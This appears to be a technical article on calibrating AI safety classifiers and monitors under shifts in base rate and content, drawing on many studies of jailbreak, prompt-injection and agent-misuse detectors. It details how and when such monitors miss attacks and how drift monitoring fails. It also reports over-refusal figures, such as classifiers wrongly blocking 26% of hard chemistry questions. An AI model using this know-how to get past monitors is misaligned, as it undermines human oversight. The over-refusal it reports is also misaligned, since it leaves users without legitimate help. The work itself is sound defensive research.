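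In that experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on 1,000 artificial cases, half from each class, and applied them to test sets with different class proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, EM estimated its share at 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. When it made up 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. The comparison may be unfair to the confusion-matrix method, because the researchers estimated the matrix on the training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. At a true share of 10%, correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with the EM estimate, 93.1% with the confusion-matrix estimate, and 94.0% with the true share. But EM's error of 4.7 percentage points at that share would make an estimate useless if the true base rate were 0.1%.

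### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM assumes that each score gives exactly how much more probable the text is if it is harmful than if it is harmless. A small miscalibration among high scores can therefore greatly change the estimated base rate. The table shows how the estimate for the million exchanges changes if the classifier flags the same exchanges but gives them a slightly different score.

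| Score of flagged exchanges | Estimated base rate | Corrected probability for a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.989 (calibrated) | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.999 | 1.1% | 92% |

With the calibrated score, EM gives the same answer as Rogan–Gladen. With a score of 0.999, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.1%, EM attributes nearly all the flags to real harm. With a score of 0.98, the expected false positives outnumber the actual flags, so EM estimates that there is no harm. Distinguishing a score of 0.989 from one of 0.999 requires thousands of harmless held-out items, as does measuring the false positive rate. EM uses more of the information in the scores, but like Rogan–Gladen, it is still sensitive to small errors in these values.

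Alexandari and colleagues tested how much calibration matters on image data sets, including CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. They randomly changed the class shares of the test data and compared the estimated ratios with the true ones. The table gives the median squared error under the strongest shift, with 8,000 labelled validation images and 8,000 unlabelled test images.

| Calibration | EM | Black-box shift estimation | Regularised variant |
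|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature plus a constant per class | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |

Without calibration, EM was by far the worst method. Temperature scaling barely helped, because it can leave the average score for a class too high or too low even on data with the training mix of classes. Adding a constant for each class, which Alexandari and colleagues call bias-corrected temperature scaling, removes this error and made EM the best method. With two classes, it amounts to Platt scaling on the log-odds. A developer can fit it on labeled held-out data with the training mix, before seeing any live traffic.

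EM's advantage was much smaller in the test most similar to a setting where harm is rare. When the researchers reduced one of the ten digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals, to 1% of the test data, EM and black-box shift estimation had nearly the same error (0.00052 and 0.00055). When they raised that digit to 90%, EM's error was about a twelfth of the other method's.

Garg and colleagues explain these results. They prove that EM's estimate approaches the true base rate as the data grows if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix, computed from the scores, is invertible. The confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to EM with a very coarse form of calibration, which replaces all scores on the same side of the threshold with one value. This discards detail, which accounts for the method's larger errors. In their experiments, EM's mean squared error was up to ten times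 lower than that of the confusion-matrix method. Their analysis also separates the error due to miscalibration from the error due to limited data. A billion exchanges can make the error due to limited data negligible, but they don't reduce the error due to miscalibration.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the most likely class to be right, not its exact probability. It starts with the items on which the classifier is most confident and counts their most likely classes. It then goes through the remaining items in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each one's scores using the class shares counted so far, and adds its most likely class to the count. A final pass repeats the correction for all items with the resulting shares. On CIFAR-10 under the strongest shift, with bias-corrected calibration and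 4,000 validation images, the method's squared error was 0.0024, compared with 0.0028 for EM. Under mild shift, its error was about half of EM's.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and counting the most likely class works poorly when harm is rare. With two classes, an item counts as harmful only if its corrected probability of harm exceeds 50%. In the million exchanges, a flagged exchange has an 8.3% chance of being harmful, so a method that counts most likely classes would count none of them as harmful once it uses the right base rate. EM would instead add the 8.3% from each flagged exchange to its estimate of the total harm.

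### Recalibrating on labelled live traffic

A small labelled sample of live traffic replaces these inferences with direct evidence. The simplest way to use it is an intercept-only fit, which adds a constant c to the log-odds of every score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, choose c so that the average corrected score in the sample equals the share of positive cases in it. The closed-form correction also adds a constant, but here the constant is estimated from the sample, so the operator does not need to know either base rate. Platt scaling on the log-odds also fits a slope, which corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. Isotonic regression can correct any error that preserves the order of the scores.

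The number of harmful examples limits the precision of all three. If the corrected probabilities are low, the standard error of c is about one divided by the square root of that number. With ten harmful examples, the 95% interval for the corrected odds runs from about half to nearly twice the estimate. With 100, it runs from about a fifth below the estimate to a fifth above.

Reviewing only high-scoring items takes far fewer reviews to find harmful ones than reviewing a random sample, and it doesn't bias the fit. Choosing items by score changes how many reviewed items have each score, but not the share of items at each score that is harmful, which is what recalibration estimates. At the 8.3% precision of the running example, 1,200 reviews of flagged exchanges yield about 100 harmful ones. The fit applies to the range of scores reviewed, and extending it to low scores assumes that the same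 constant holds there.

The table gives approximate minimums for knowing the corrected odds to within a fifth, calculated from the standard errors of each fit.

| Method | Harmful examples | Reviews of flagged items | Random reviews at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 100 | 1,200 | 100,000 |
| Platt scaling, near the middle of the sample's scores | 200 | 2,400 | 200,000 |
| Platt scaling, over nearly the whole range of scores | 500 | 6,000 | 500,000 |
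| Isotonic regression with ten steps | 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,000,000 |

Here "near the middle" means within one standard deviation of the average log-odds in the sample, and "nearly the whole range" means within two. Platt scaling needs more examples because an error in the slope has a larger effect on scores farther from the middle. Isotonic regression estimates a separate frequency for each step, and it assigns a probability of exactly zero to the lowest scores if reviewers find no harm among them. A team with 100 harmful examples should therefore fit only the intercept and check whether the remaining errors show a pattern before trying a more flexible method.

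The base rate can also be estimated from labelled and unlabelled traffic together. Fiedler describes an estimator, PPI++, that takes the base rate in a labelled random sample and adjusts it according to how far the sample's flag rate differs from that of all traffic. It was much more stable than Rogan–Gladen with weak judges. But the unlabelled traffic helps little when harm is rare and precision is low. In the running example, flags and harm correlate so weakly (0.27) that a million unlabelled exchanges would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 7%.

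A correction that improves the scores on average can still make decisions worse. Li and colleagues applied an intercept-only correction to risk scores for lung cancer patients, 22.8% of whom had the predicted event. Conformal prediction then gave each patient a set of possible labels, designed to include the right one for at least 90% of patients. The system released patients without human review if their set contained only "no event". After the correction it released more patients, including some who did have the event. The 90% guarantee applies to all patients together, so the errors it allows could all fall on patients who had the event. At this base rate, it guarantees that the set includes the right label for only 56% of those patients, and if they made up less than 10% of the total, it would guarantee nothing for them. Li and colleagues therefore use separate sets of labelled patients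 to fit the correction, set the threshold and count the missed cases, so each step needs its own positive examples.

### Models with no known training base rate

The closed-form correction and EM both start from the training base rate. A general-purpose language model that moderates content from written instructions has no such rate, because it never trained on a labelled set for the task, but its scores still lean towards some answers. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) replaces the missing rate with the implicit prior, the model's average prediction on a development set, which can be calculated without labels.

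Depending on the rate it starts from, EM can estimate a change in the base rate when none has occurred. Suppose a model's scores average 60% on a set in which half the items are harmful. If EM starts from the true rate of 50%, the first pass on that same set returns 60%, and later passes move further from 50%. If it starts from 60%, it stays there. Alexandari and colleagues proved that, with enough data, EM keeps its starting rate on unshifted data only if that rate is the model's average prediction. However, Zhang and colleagues got better estimates on their image data by starting from the label frequencies in the validation set, so the better starting point may depend on the classifier.

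Iqbal and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the user supplies instead of writing text. They resampled test items from five public data sets to simulate changes in the class shares. The models' implicit priors were often far from the true shares. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts, three such models gave hate speech an average probability of between 44% and 58%, although it made up only 30.9% of the posts.

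For Jev, a commercial model, EM with the implicit prior reduced the ECE under shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on HateXplain, the two data sets where Jev's calibration was worst. The researchers found no significant effect on the other three. Starting EM from the true class shares raised the ECE on financial news from 10.7% to 17.2%, while the implicit prior lowered it to 8.9%. With the true shares as the starting point, EM treats the model's tendency to favour certain answers as a change in class frequencies, which can't remove that tendency.

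Labels helped far more than the label-free correction. Averaged over 200 simulated shifts, Jev's ECE on HateXplain fell from 27.1% to 25.4% with the label-free correction and to 7.1% with bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM. The labelled development set for HateXplain had 1,921 posts, and those for the other tasks had between 498 and 2,994 items. These sets had the original class shares, so most of the improvement came from correcting errors that existed before any shift. Most of the simulated shifts were much smaller than a move from 50% to 0.1%. The ECE measured confidence in the predicted class, which can hide errors in the harm score.

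The implicit prior can correct for a change in the base rate since the development set, but not for a model that overstated the risk from the beginning. Suppose a guard model's scores average 5% on live traffic in which 0.1% of exchanges are harmful. If an operator uses that average as the implicit prior and then runs EM on the same traffic, EM will estimate a base rate of 5%. The implicit prior has to come from data on which the average score matches the true share of harmful exchanges, and checking that requires labels.

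Labels also remove the need to know the training base rate. An operator can run another company's guard model on a labelled test set and fit a slope and an intercept to its scores. This calibrates the scores to the test set's base rate, whatever data the model was trained on, so the operator can use that rate in place of the training rate in the closed-form correction or EM.

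## When the content changes as well as the base rate

The closed-form correction, the confusion-matrix method and EM all assume prior shift, in which only the base rate changes. In practice the content often changes too, which changes recall and the false positive rate.

Harmless traffic changes when a product gains users in another language or profession. A chatbot that becomes popular with security engineers will receive more hard negatives. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem in diagnostic tests a spectrum effect. Harmful traffic changes because the people sending it adapt when a classifier blocks one kind of request, so later harmful requests no longer come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

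Staged training examples may never have resembled live traffic. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions. The token "2026" appears in 74% of its harmless training sessions and 5% of its attacked ones because the generator used different templates for the two. A detector that read the full text had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.52 on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo. None of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. Correcting for the base rate can't fix a classifier that ranks items at random.

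### Two assumptions, two estimates

An operator who has labelled one month of traffic can assume that either the distribution of scores within each class or the calibration curve will stay the same the next month. Prior shift leaves the first unchanged. The second is the share of items at each score that are harmful. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) show that common methods for estimating a base rate rely on one assumption or the other. Both can hold only if the base rate stays the same, because if the content within each class stays the same, a change in the base rate changes the share of harmful items at every score.

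Suppose the operator knows from reviews of the million exchanges that the classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and that 8.3% of flagged exchanges and 0.01% of the rest are harmful. The next month, the flag rate doubles from 1.09% to 2.18%. The two assumptions give these base rates:

fixed content: (2.18% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1.33%

fixed calibration curve: 2.18% × 8.3% + 97.82% × 0.01% = 0.19%

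The two estimates differ sevenfold. If the content is fixed, nearly all the extra flags must be real harm, and precision rises to 55%. If the curve is fixed, the new flags are as unreliable as the old ones, and precision stays at 8.3%. A new topic could also have brought in more hard negatives, making every extra flag false. The base rate would still be 0.1% and precision would be 4.1%, but neither calculation would reveal this. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen flags would show whether precision is near 55%, but distinguishing 8.3% from 4.1% takes about 300.

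Assuming fixed content magnifies any change in the flag rate. If the flag rate fell to 0.9%, the estimated base rate would be negative. Assuming a fixed curve dampens changes, because the estimate must stay between 0.01% and 8.3%. The choice of assumption also affects whether to adjust the scores. If the curve is fixed, scores calibrated last month are still calibrated, and adjusting them for a supposed change in the base rate would introduce an error.

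Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. They estimated the calibration curve on one data set and then estimated the share of positive items in another.

| What stayed fixed | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming fixed content | Estimate assuming a fixed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Content of each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
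| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong assumption did little damage with the strong classifier and a lot with the weak one. But when harmful content is rare, even a classifier that looks strong can behave like the weak one, as the sevenfold gap in the example shows.

Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking what causes what. A disease causes symptoms, so the symptoms of sick people should stay the same when the disease spreads, which favours the assumption of fixed content. With toxic comments, the words cause readers to judge a comment toxic, which better fits the assumption of a fixed curve. Misuse of an AI system is arguably more like the disease case, since a person's aim shapes the request, although people with the same aim can change how they pursue it.

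A fixed calibration curve can become inaccurate even when the correct label for each text stays the same. For example, if novelists' questions about poisons and real poisoners' questions both score 0.7, the share of harmful items at that score falls when more novelists sign up. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) describes a classifier for political comments whose scores were much more likely to be right in Reddit's political forums than in its other forums, so the researchers fitted a separate curve for each group.

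Wu and Resnick also applied both assumptions to comments about news stories in 2022. They collected labels for about 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, then used scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, to estimate the share of toxic comments each week. Towards the end of the year, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit when they assumed the content of each class was fixed, and more toxic when they assumed the curve was fixed. The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did.

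In May 2022 Perspective started to return much lower scores for many comments, which accidentally provided a test of the two assumptions. Estimates based on fixed content dropped sharply, while those based on a fixed curve barely moved once the curve was refitted to the new version's scores. Toxicity is unlikely to have fallen on all three platforms that week, so Wu and Resnick consider the fixed curve more plausible for this task. They recommend a similar check with two independent classifiers. If both give similar estimates under only one of the assumptions, that assumption is more credible. Two classifiers that make the same errors could give the same wrong estimate, so labelling a second sample is safer.

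### Thresholds on unfamiliar harmless traffic

Even between two collections of ordinary chats, the share of prompts that a threshold flags can change substantially. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested four guard models and three detectors that read the protected model's internal activity, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

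Karne applied the same filters to both collections, but 79% of the LMSYS prompts were in English, compared with 46% of WildChat's, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal details. The filters may also have missed some harmful prompts, so part of the difference could be real.

At a base rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, an increase in the false positive rate from 1% to 3.6% cuts precision from 8.3% to 2.4%. A higher false positive rate also inflates estimates of the base rate. An operator who measured a 1% false positive rate on WildChat and then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to traffic like LMSYS would estimate a base rate of 1.1% to 2.9%, even if the traffic contained no harmful content.

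Curated prompts are a poor substitute for live traffic when setting thresholds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of curated instructions. At those thresholds, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on which language model it was protecting. The researchers used only 200 Dolly prompts to set the thresholds, but an equally small sample of real users' prompts gave fewer false positives, so the high rates came from the kind of prompt rather than the sample size.

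Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false positive rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On Llama 2, however, the average share of attacks it caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% had depended on flagging 24% of real users' harmless prompts. With the false positive limit set at 1% instead of 5%, MTK caught 12.5% of attacks. The averages also hid large differences between attack families. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family but caught only 0.2% of its attacks at the 5% limit.

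A guardrail can produce no false positives in a calibration test and still produce many when the content changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail on replies from two AI agents. At the chosen threshold, it flagged none of the 192 harmless replies from each agent, which would normally suggest a false positive rate below about 1.6%. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one agent and 69 of 192 from the other.

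Confidence thresholds have the same weakness. The guard model in *UniGuard* (2026) decides cases itself when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refers the rest to a person or a stronger model. Without the paper's proposed calibration step, a threshold chosen to let the model decide 80% of cases let it decide only 34% to 42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks, which would have roughly tripled the share referred.

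Resetting the threshold on harmless items from the new setting usually corrects the false positive rate. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless items flagged up to 79% on a different data set. Resetting the threshold met the researchers' criterion in every configuration they tested, but they checked this on the same data they used for the reset, not on later traffic.

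### A domain the detector has never seen

When harm is rare, nearly all live traffic is harmless, so an operator can reset a threshold without labels by choosing one that flags a fixed share of recent traffic. Abbasi and colleagues tested this method on their agent detectors. AgentDrift's sessions fall into five domains, such as email and banking. They trained the detectors on four domains and tested them on the fifth. No tool appears in more than one domain, so every tool in the test was new to the detectors.

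With the threshold fixed, the false positive rate of the logistic regression that used tool counts and behaviour rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%. This was partly because a session with no familiar tools has a count of zero for every tool. This unusual pattern added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the log-odds of every session, which multiplies the predicted odds of an attack by five to seven. Someone who looked only at the number of alerts could easily mistake the increase for a wave of attacks.

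The researchers then used 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain to find a threshold that restored the old alert rate. This lowered the average false positive rate across domains to between 22% and 31%. When 2% of sessions were attacks, the same method reduced recall to between 12% and 27% for the neural network that read tool calls in sequence. The network had become much worse at ranking sessions, so even at the old alert rate, few of its alerts were for attacks.

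Randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training helped the network much more. In a separate test that gradually removed familiar tool names, the false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74% for the network trained without hidden names, but stayed between 5% and 7% for the one trained with them. Hiding names fixes only one cause of failure. A detector that read each step as text, and so could handle unknown names, still flagged too much in three domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

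### New types of attack

A detector can also fail because the attacks change. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on prompt injections. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, then kept the same for the others. The detectors missed 53% to 84% of attacks even in the original benchmark, and 69% to 97% of one unfamiliar type. On average, the missed attacks had scores of 0.01 or less, so anyone treating the score as a probability would have considered them almost certainly safe. ProtectAI v2 also flagged 40% of ordinary documents and 46% of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks.

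Some of these failures came from a poorly set threshold and others from poor ranking. A general-purpose language model that Biswas used as a judge missed 81% of the unfamiliar attacks, but its AUROC was 0.91, so a lower threshold could have caught many of them. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same attacks, which is worse than chance, so no threshold would have made it useful. An operator also can't avoid the problem by picking the best detector in advance. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that the best design changed with the test setting.

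The missed attacks barely affected the overall ECE. On one new attack type, the larger Prompt Guard model's scores for the attacks were an average of 91 percentage points below 1. Its ECE still looked acceptable, at 6.2%, because only 60 of the 838 test items were attacks.

However, the 91% gap is not evidence of miscalibration. In the million exchanges, a perfectly calibrated classifier that scores flagged exchanges at 8.3% and the rest at 0.01% would have a 93% gap on the harmful ones. The 91% gap does show that the detector can't recognise these attacks with any confidence, but recall at a stated false positive rate shows this more clearly.

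### Changes to the underlying model

A classifier's input can change even when users behave as before. Many safety classifiers are small models that take an embedding as input, which is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. When a developer updates the language model, the same text gets a different embedding, and a classifier trained on the old embeddings may fail.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to detect toxic online comments, then simulated a change in content by adding noise to the comments' embeddings. The classifier's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 without noise. Noise they describe as 2% to 3% of the embedding's length reduced it to about 0.5, no better than chance, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring it would not have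 revealed how badly the classifier was failing.

The experiment probably exaggerates how fragile these classifiers are. By the paper's formula, the 2% is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the embedding's 896 or more dimensions, so the noise vector is about 60% as long as the embedding itself. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that random noise may differ greatly from the effect of a real update. Either way, there is a simple remedy. Developers can rerun the classifier on a labelled test set after every update and retrain it if its performance has fallen. This won't detect changes in what users send.

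### Monitoring drift and repairing it

Operators can watch for changes in live traffic without labels by comparing recent scores with earlier ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |share of recent scores up to s − share of reference scores up to s|

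The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set on normal traffic. In 800 simulated runs with four classifiers, it detected 86.8% of shifts without a false alarm in a matching stream that had not shifted. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 items on average. But the new material was mostly harmful and the reference material harmless, so both the base rate and the content changed enormously. An alarm doesn't show which of the two changed, or whether the classifier has become less accurate. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on varied traffic until Leong recalibrated the limit.

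Small changes are much harder to detect. With 100 recent and 100 reference scores, a standard test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 0.19, so it will usually miss a change that affects much less than a fifth of the traffic. A rise in the base rate from 0.1% to 1% would add about one harmful item to a window of 100. Changes within one category also may not show up in the total. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that signs of attacks on identity groups changed over time in a set of news comments while the overall drift monitor raised no alert.

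Unlabelled traffic does not show a change in which texts count as harmful, such as one caused by a new policy or a new kind of scam. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated changes in outcomes while keeping the inputs the same. Its monitor detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proposes a method that tries to estimate the classifier's mistakes instead of monitoring its scores. The method adds two small logistic regressions that take a guard model's internal state as input. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other estimates this for "unsafe" verdicts. Both learn from examples labelled under the operator's own policy. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. A sustained rise in the number of suspect verdicts triggers an alarm. Harmful items that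 the guard model passes don't increase its flag rate, but they can increase the number of suspect "safe" verdicts.

The researchers tested the alarm in 100 runs, ten for each of ten harm categories that the added models had not been trained on. In each run, the new category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 7,300 items, some 420 of them from the new category. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any new category. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the scores detected the new category in all 100 runs, slightly later (at 13.4%) but with no false alarms. Neither result shows whether a monitor would detect a rise from 0.1% to 1%.

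After an alarm, the operator labels recent items and retrains the two added models but not the guard model. An update passes if recall and the share of harmless items blocked are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift. With up to 1,500 labels per run, 79 of 100 runs produced an update that passed, using a median of 600 labels. For the rest, Sandoval and Topcu recommend fine-tuning the guard model, which worked the one time they tried it.

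Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 runs described as "repaired," and the median change was 1.4 points. The test used 300 labels, which gave recall a standard error of three to seven points, so many updates could have passed or failed by chance. The method also requires access to the guard model's internal state, which operators who use another company's classifier through an API may not have.

Each repair adds the new category to the reference traffic, so repeated repairs can make the monitor less sensitive. When the researchers introduced several categories in succession, two of five sequences ended with a category that set off no alarm. Nobody labels anything without an alarm, so the operator still needs to review a regular random sample of all traffic.

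## Setting the threshold

Even with accurate probabilities, an operator has to decide how likely harm must be before the system acts. Suppose an exchange has a probability p of being harmful, a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN. Flagging is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of letting the exchange through is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

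p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. This is the simplest case of Elkan's rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost given the item's probabilities. The threshold doesn't depend on the base rate because a calibrated probability already accounts for it.

The rule applies to exchanges at the threshold, not to the average flagged exchange. In the million exchanges with 1,000 harmful ones, 8.3% of flags are correct, so flagging does more good than harm overall if a miss is worse than 11 false alarms. But exchanges just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than the average flagged exchange, so the operator may be accepting 50 or 100 false alarms there for each additional harmful exchange caught.

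Human review changes the calculation slightly because reviewers spend time on every flag, including correct ones. If c is the value of the time a review takes and H is the size of the harm it would prevent, in the same units, flagging is worthwhile when p, the probability that the item is harmful, is above c/H.

### What a default threshold implies

A guard model that outputs the more likely verdict word implicitly uses a threshold of 0.5. If its probabilities are calibrated, this threshold treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. But if the model was trained on balanced data and one in 1,000 live exchanges is harmful, an exchange that scores 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Flagging it makes sense only if one miss is at least as bad as 999 false alarms.

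For a classifier trained at a 50% base rate, a threshold t on the raw score and a live base rate b imply this ratio of costs:

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t × (1 − b) / b

| Threshold on the raw score | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

A cost ratio of 999 may be too low for help with a biological weapon and is far too high for a mild insult, but a default threshold of 0.5 applies it to both. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that base rates and costs affect the best decision only through the ratio of b × C_FN to (1 − b) × C_FP. When harm is rare, overestimating the base rate tenfold therefore has almost the same effect as overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold. Few operators know the cost of a miss to within a factor of ten, so a base rate that is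 off by a factor of two is often not the largest source of error.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's near-total block on biology queries to produce many false positives, but justified it on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be a misuse probability of about one in a million. Checking calibration at that level would take many millions of labels, so when misses are that much worse, an operator is in practice deciding which topics to block.

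### Flagging a fixed share of traffic

With a flag budget, the operator doesn't need to estimate probabilities or decide how bad each kind of error is. The operator sets the threshold so that a fixed share of ordinary traffic, such as 0.1%, scores above it. Abbasi and colleagues did much the same when they reset their detectors for a new domain. Prior shift doesn't undermine this method, but the sample of traffic has to be large. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, only ten score above a 0.1% threshold, so the true flag rate could be half the target or nearly twice it.

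Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, set thresholds for monitors of AI agents using only harmless sessions. They argue that reviewers' capacity, rather than a target for precision, determines the flagging budget in practice. They also treat a limit on false positives as equivalent to a limit on all flags, because harmless sessions make up most flags when misuse is rare. The two limits are no longer equivalent when the budget is close to the base rate. If both are 0.1%, a perfect classifier would use the whole budget on harmful sessions.

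A limit on the false positive rate can be impossible to meet if many sessions get the same score. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues built gave the maximum score to about a quarter of harmless sessions, so any threshold that flagged anything would put the false positive rate above 10%. The operator could review a random selection of the sessions tied at the maximum, but would then miss many of the harmful ones among them.

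The main limitation of a budget is that it doesn't show recall, the share of attacks a detector catches. *Escalate or Close* (2026) compared detectors of web attacks on families of attack held out from training. Each threshold was set to escalate 0.1% of harmless requests, so all the detectors would have sent reviewers about the same number of false alarms. Jev, the commercial decision model, escalated 82% to 97% of the attacks in each family. ModernBERT, a small language model, escalated 6% of one family and 31% of another, and a simple model based on short sequences of text escalated 0% and 4%. One rule-based detector gave most attacks in one family exactly 5 points, but the budget put the threshold above 5, so the detector escalated only 11% of that family.

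A flag budget also limits recall. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a system that flags 0.1% of traffic can catch at most a tenth of the harmful portion. An operator who keeps resetting the threshold to hold the flag rate at 0.1% also won't see a rise in flags during a wave of attacks, as they would with a fixed threshold.

Budgets work well when a review team can handle only so many cases, or when the operator wants to limit how many users a block affects. The cost rule suits automatic responses, whose cost per item hardly depends on volume, but it requires scores calibrated on live traffic. It also doesn't account for review capacity, so a threshold of 1% could be right for each item and still produce 50,000 flags a day for a team that can review 5,000.

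An operator can check a budget against the cost rule by reviewing items just above the threshold. If 6 of 300 are harmful, the budget implies that one miss is as bad as about 49 false alarms. The 95% interval is roughly 22 to 135, which is precise enough to show whether the trade-off is reasonable. The operator doesn't need a calibrated score or a known base rate for this check.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

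Anthropic has published thresholds and flag rates for several versions of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that reads prompts and one that reads the model's replies as it writes them. Their training examples were largely synthetic, generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content (the "constitution"). A prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable.

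For an improved version covering only chemical weapons, the researchers tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They chose the combination that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives:

- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns
- a rate of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts
- an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals.

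On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could be about 0.2 to 0.6 points from sampling error alone.

The average covers large differences between users. The same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. On WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions at the same level of robustness.

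A flag budget set on all traffic can't reveal that a classifier wrongly blocks many conversations of one uncommon kind. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled the GPQA questions, blocking 26% of those conversations would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall flag rate. Researchers who complain of wrongful flags can therefore be right even when the overall rate is low, so an operator needs a separate limit for each group likely to send hard negatives.

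In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four newer systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first used separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The second used an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its prompt. The third and fourth had two stages. The researchers set the first two systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and set the third system's second stage to flag 0.1% when used alone.

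| System | Covers | Production traffic refused | Sent to a second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four weapon types | about 44% | – |
| 2025 improved | All four weapon types | about 1.74% | – |
| 2025 improved | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without it | – |
| 2026 separate classifiers | All four weapon types | 0.073% | – |
| 2026 exchange classifier | All four weapon types | 0.038% | – |
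| 2026 two-stage | All four weapon types | 0.036% | about 10% |
| 2026 final | All four weapon types | 0.050% | about 5.5% |

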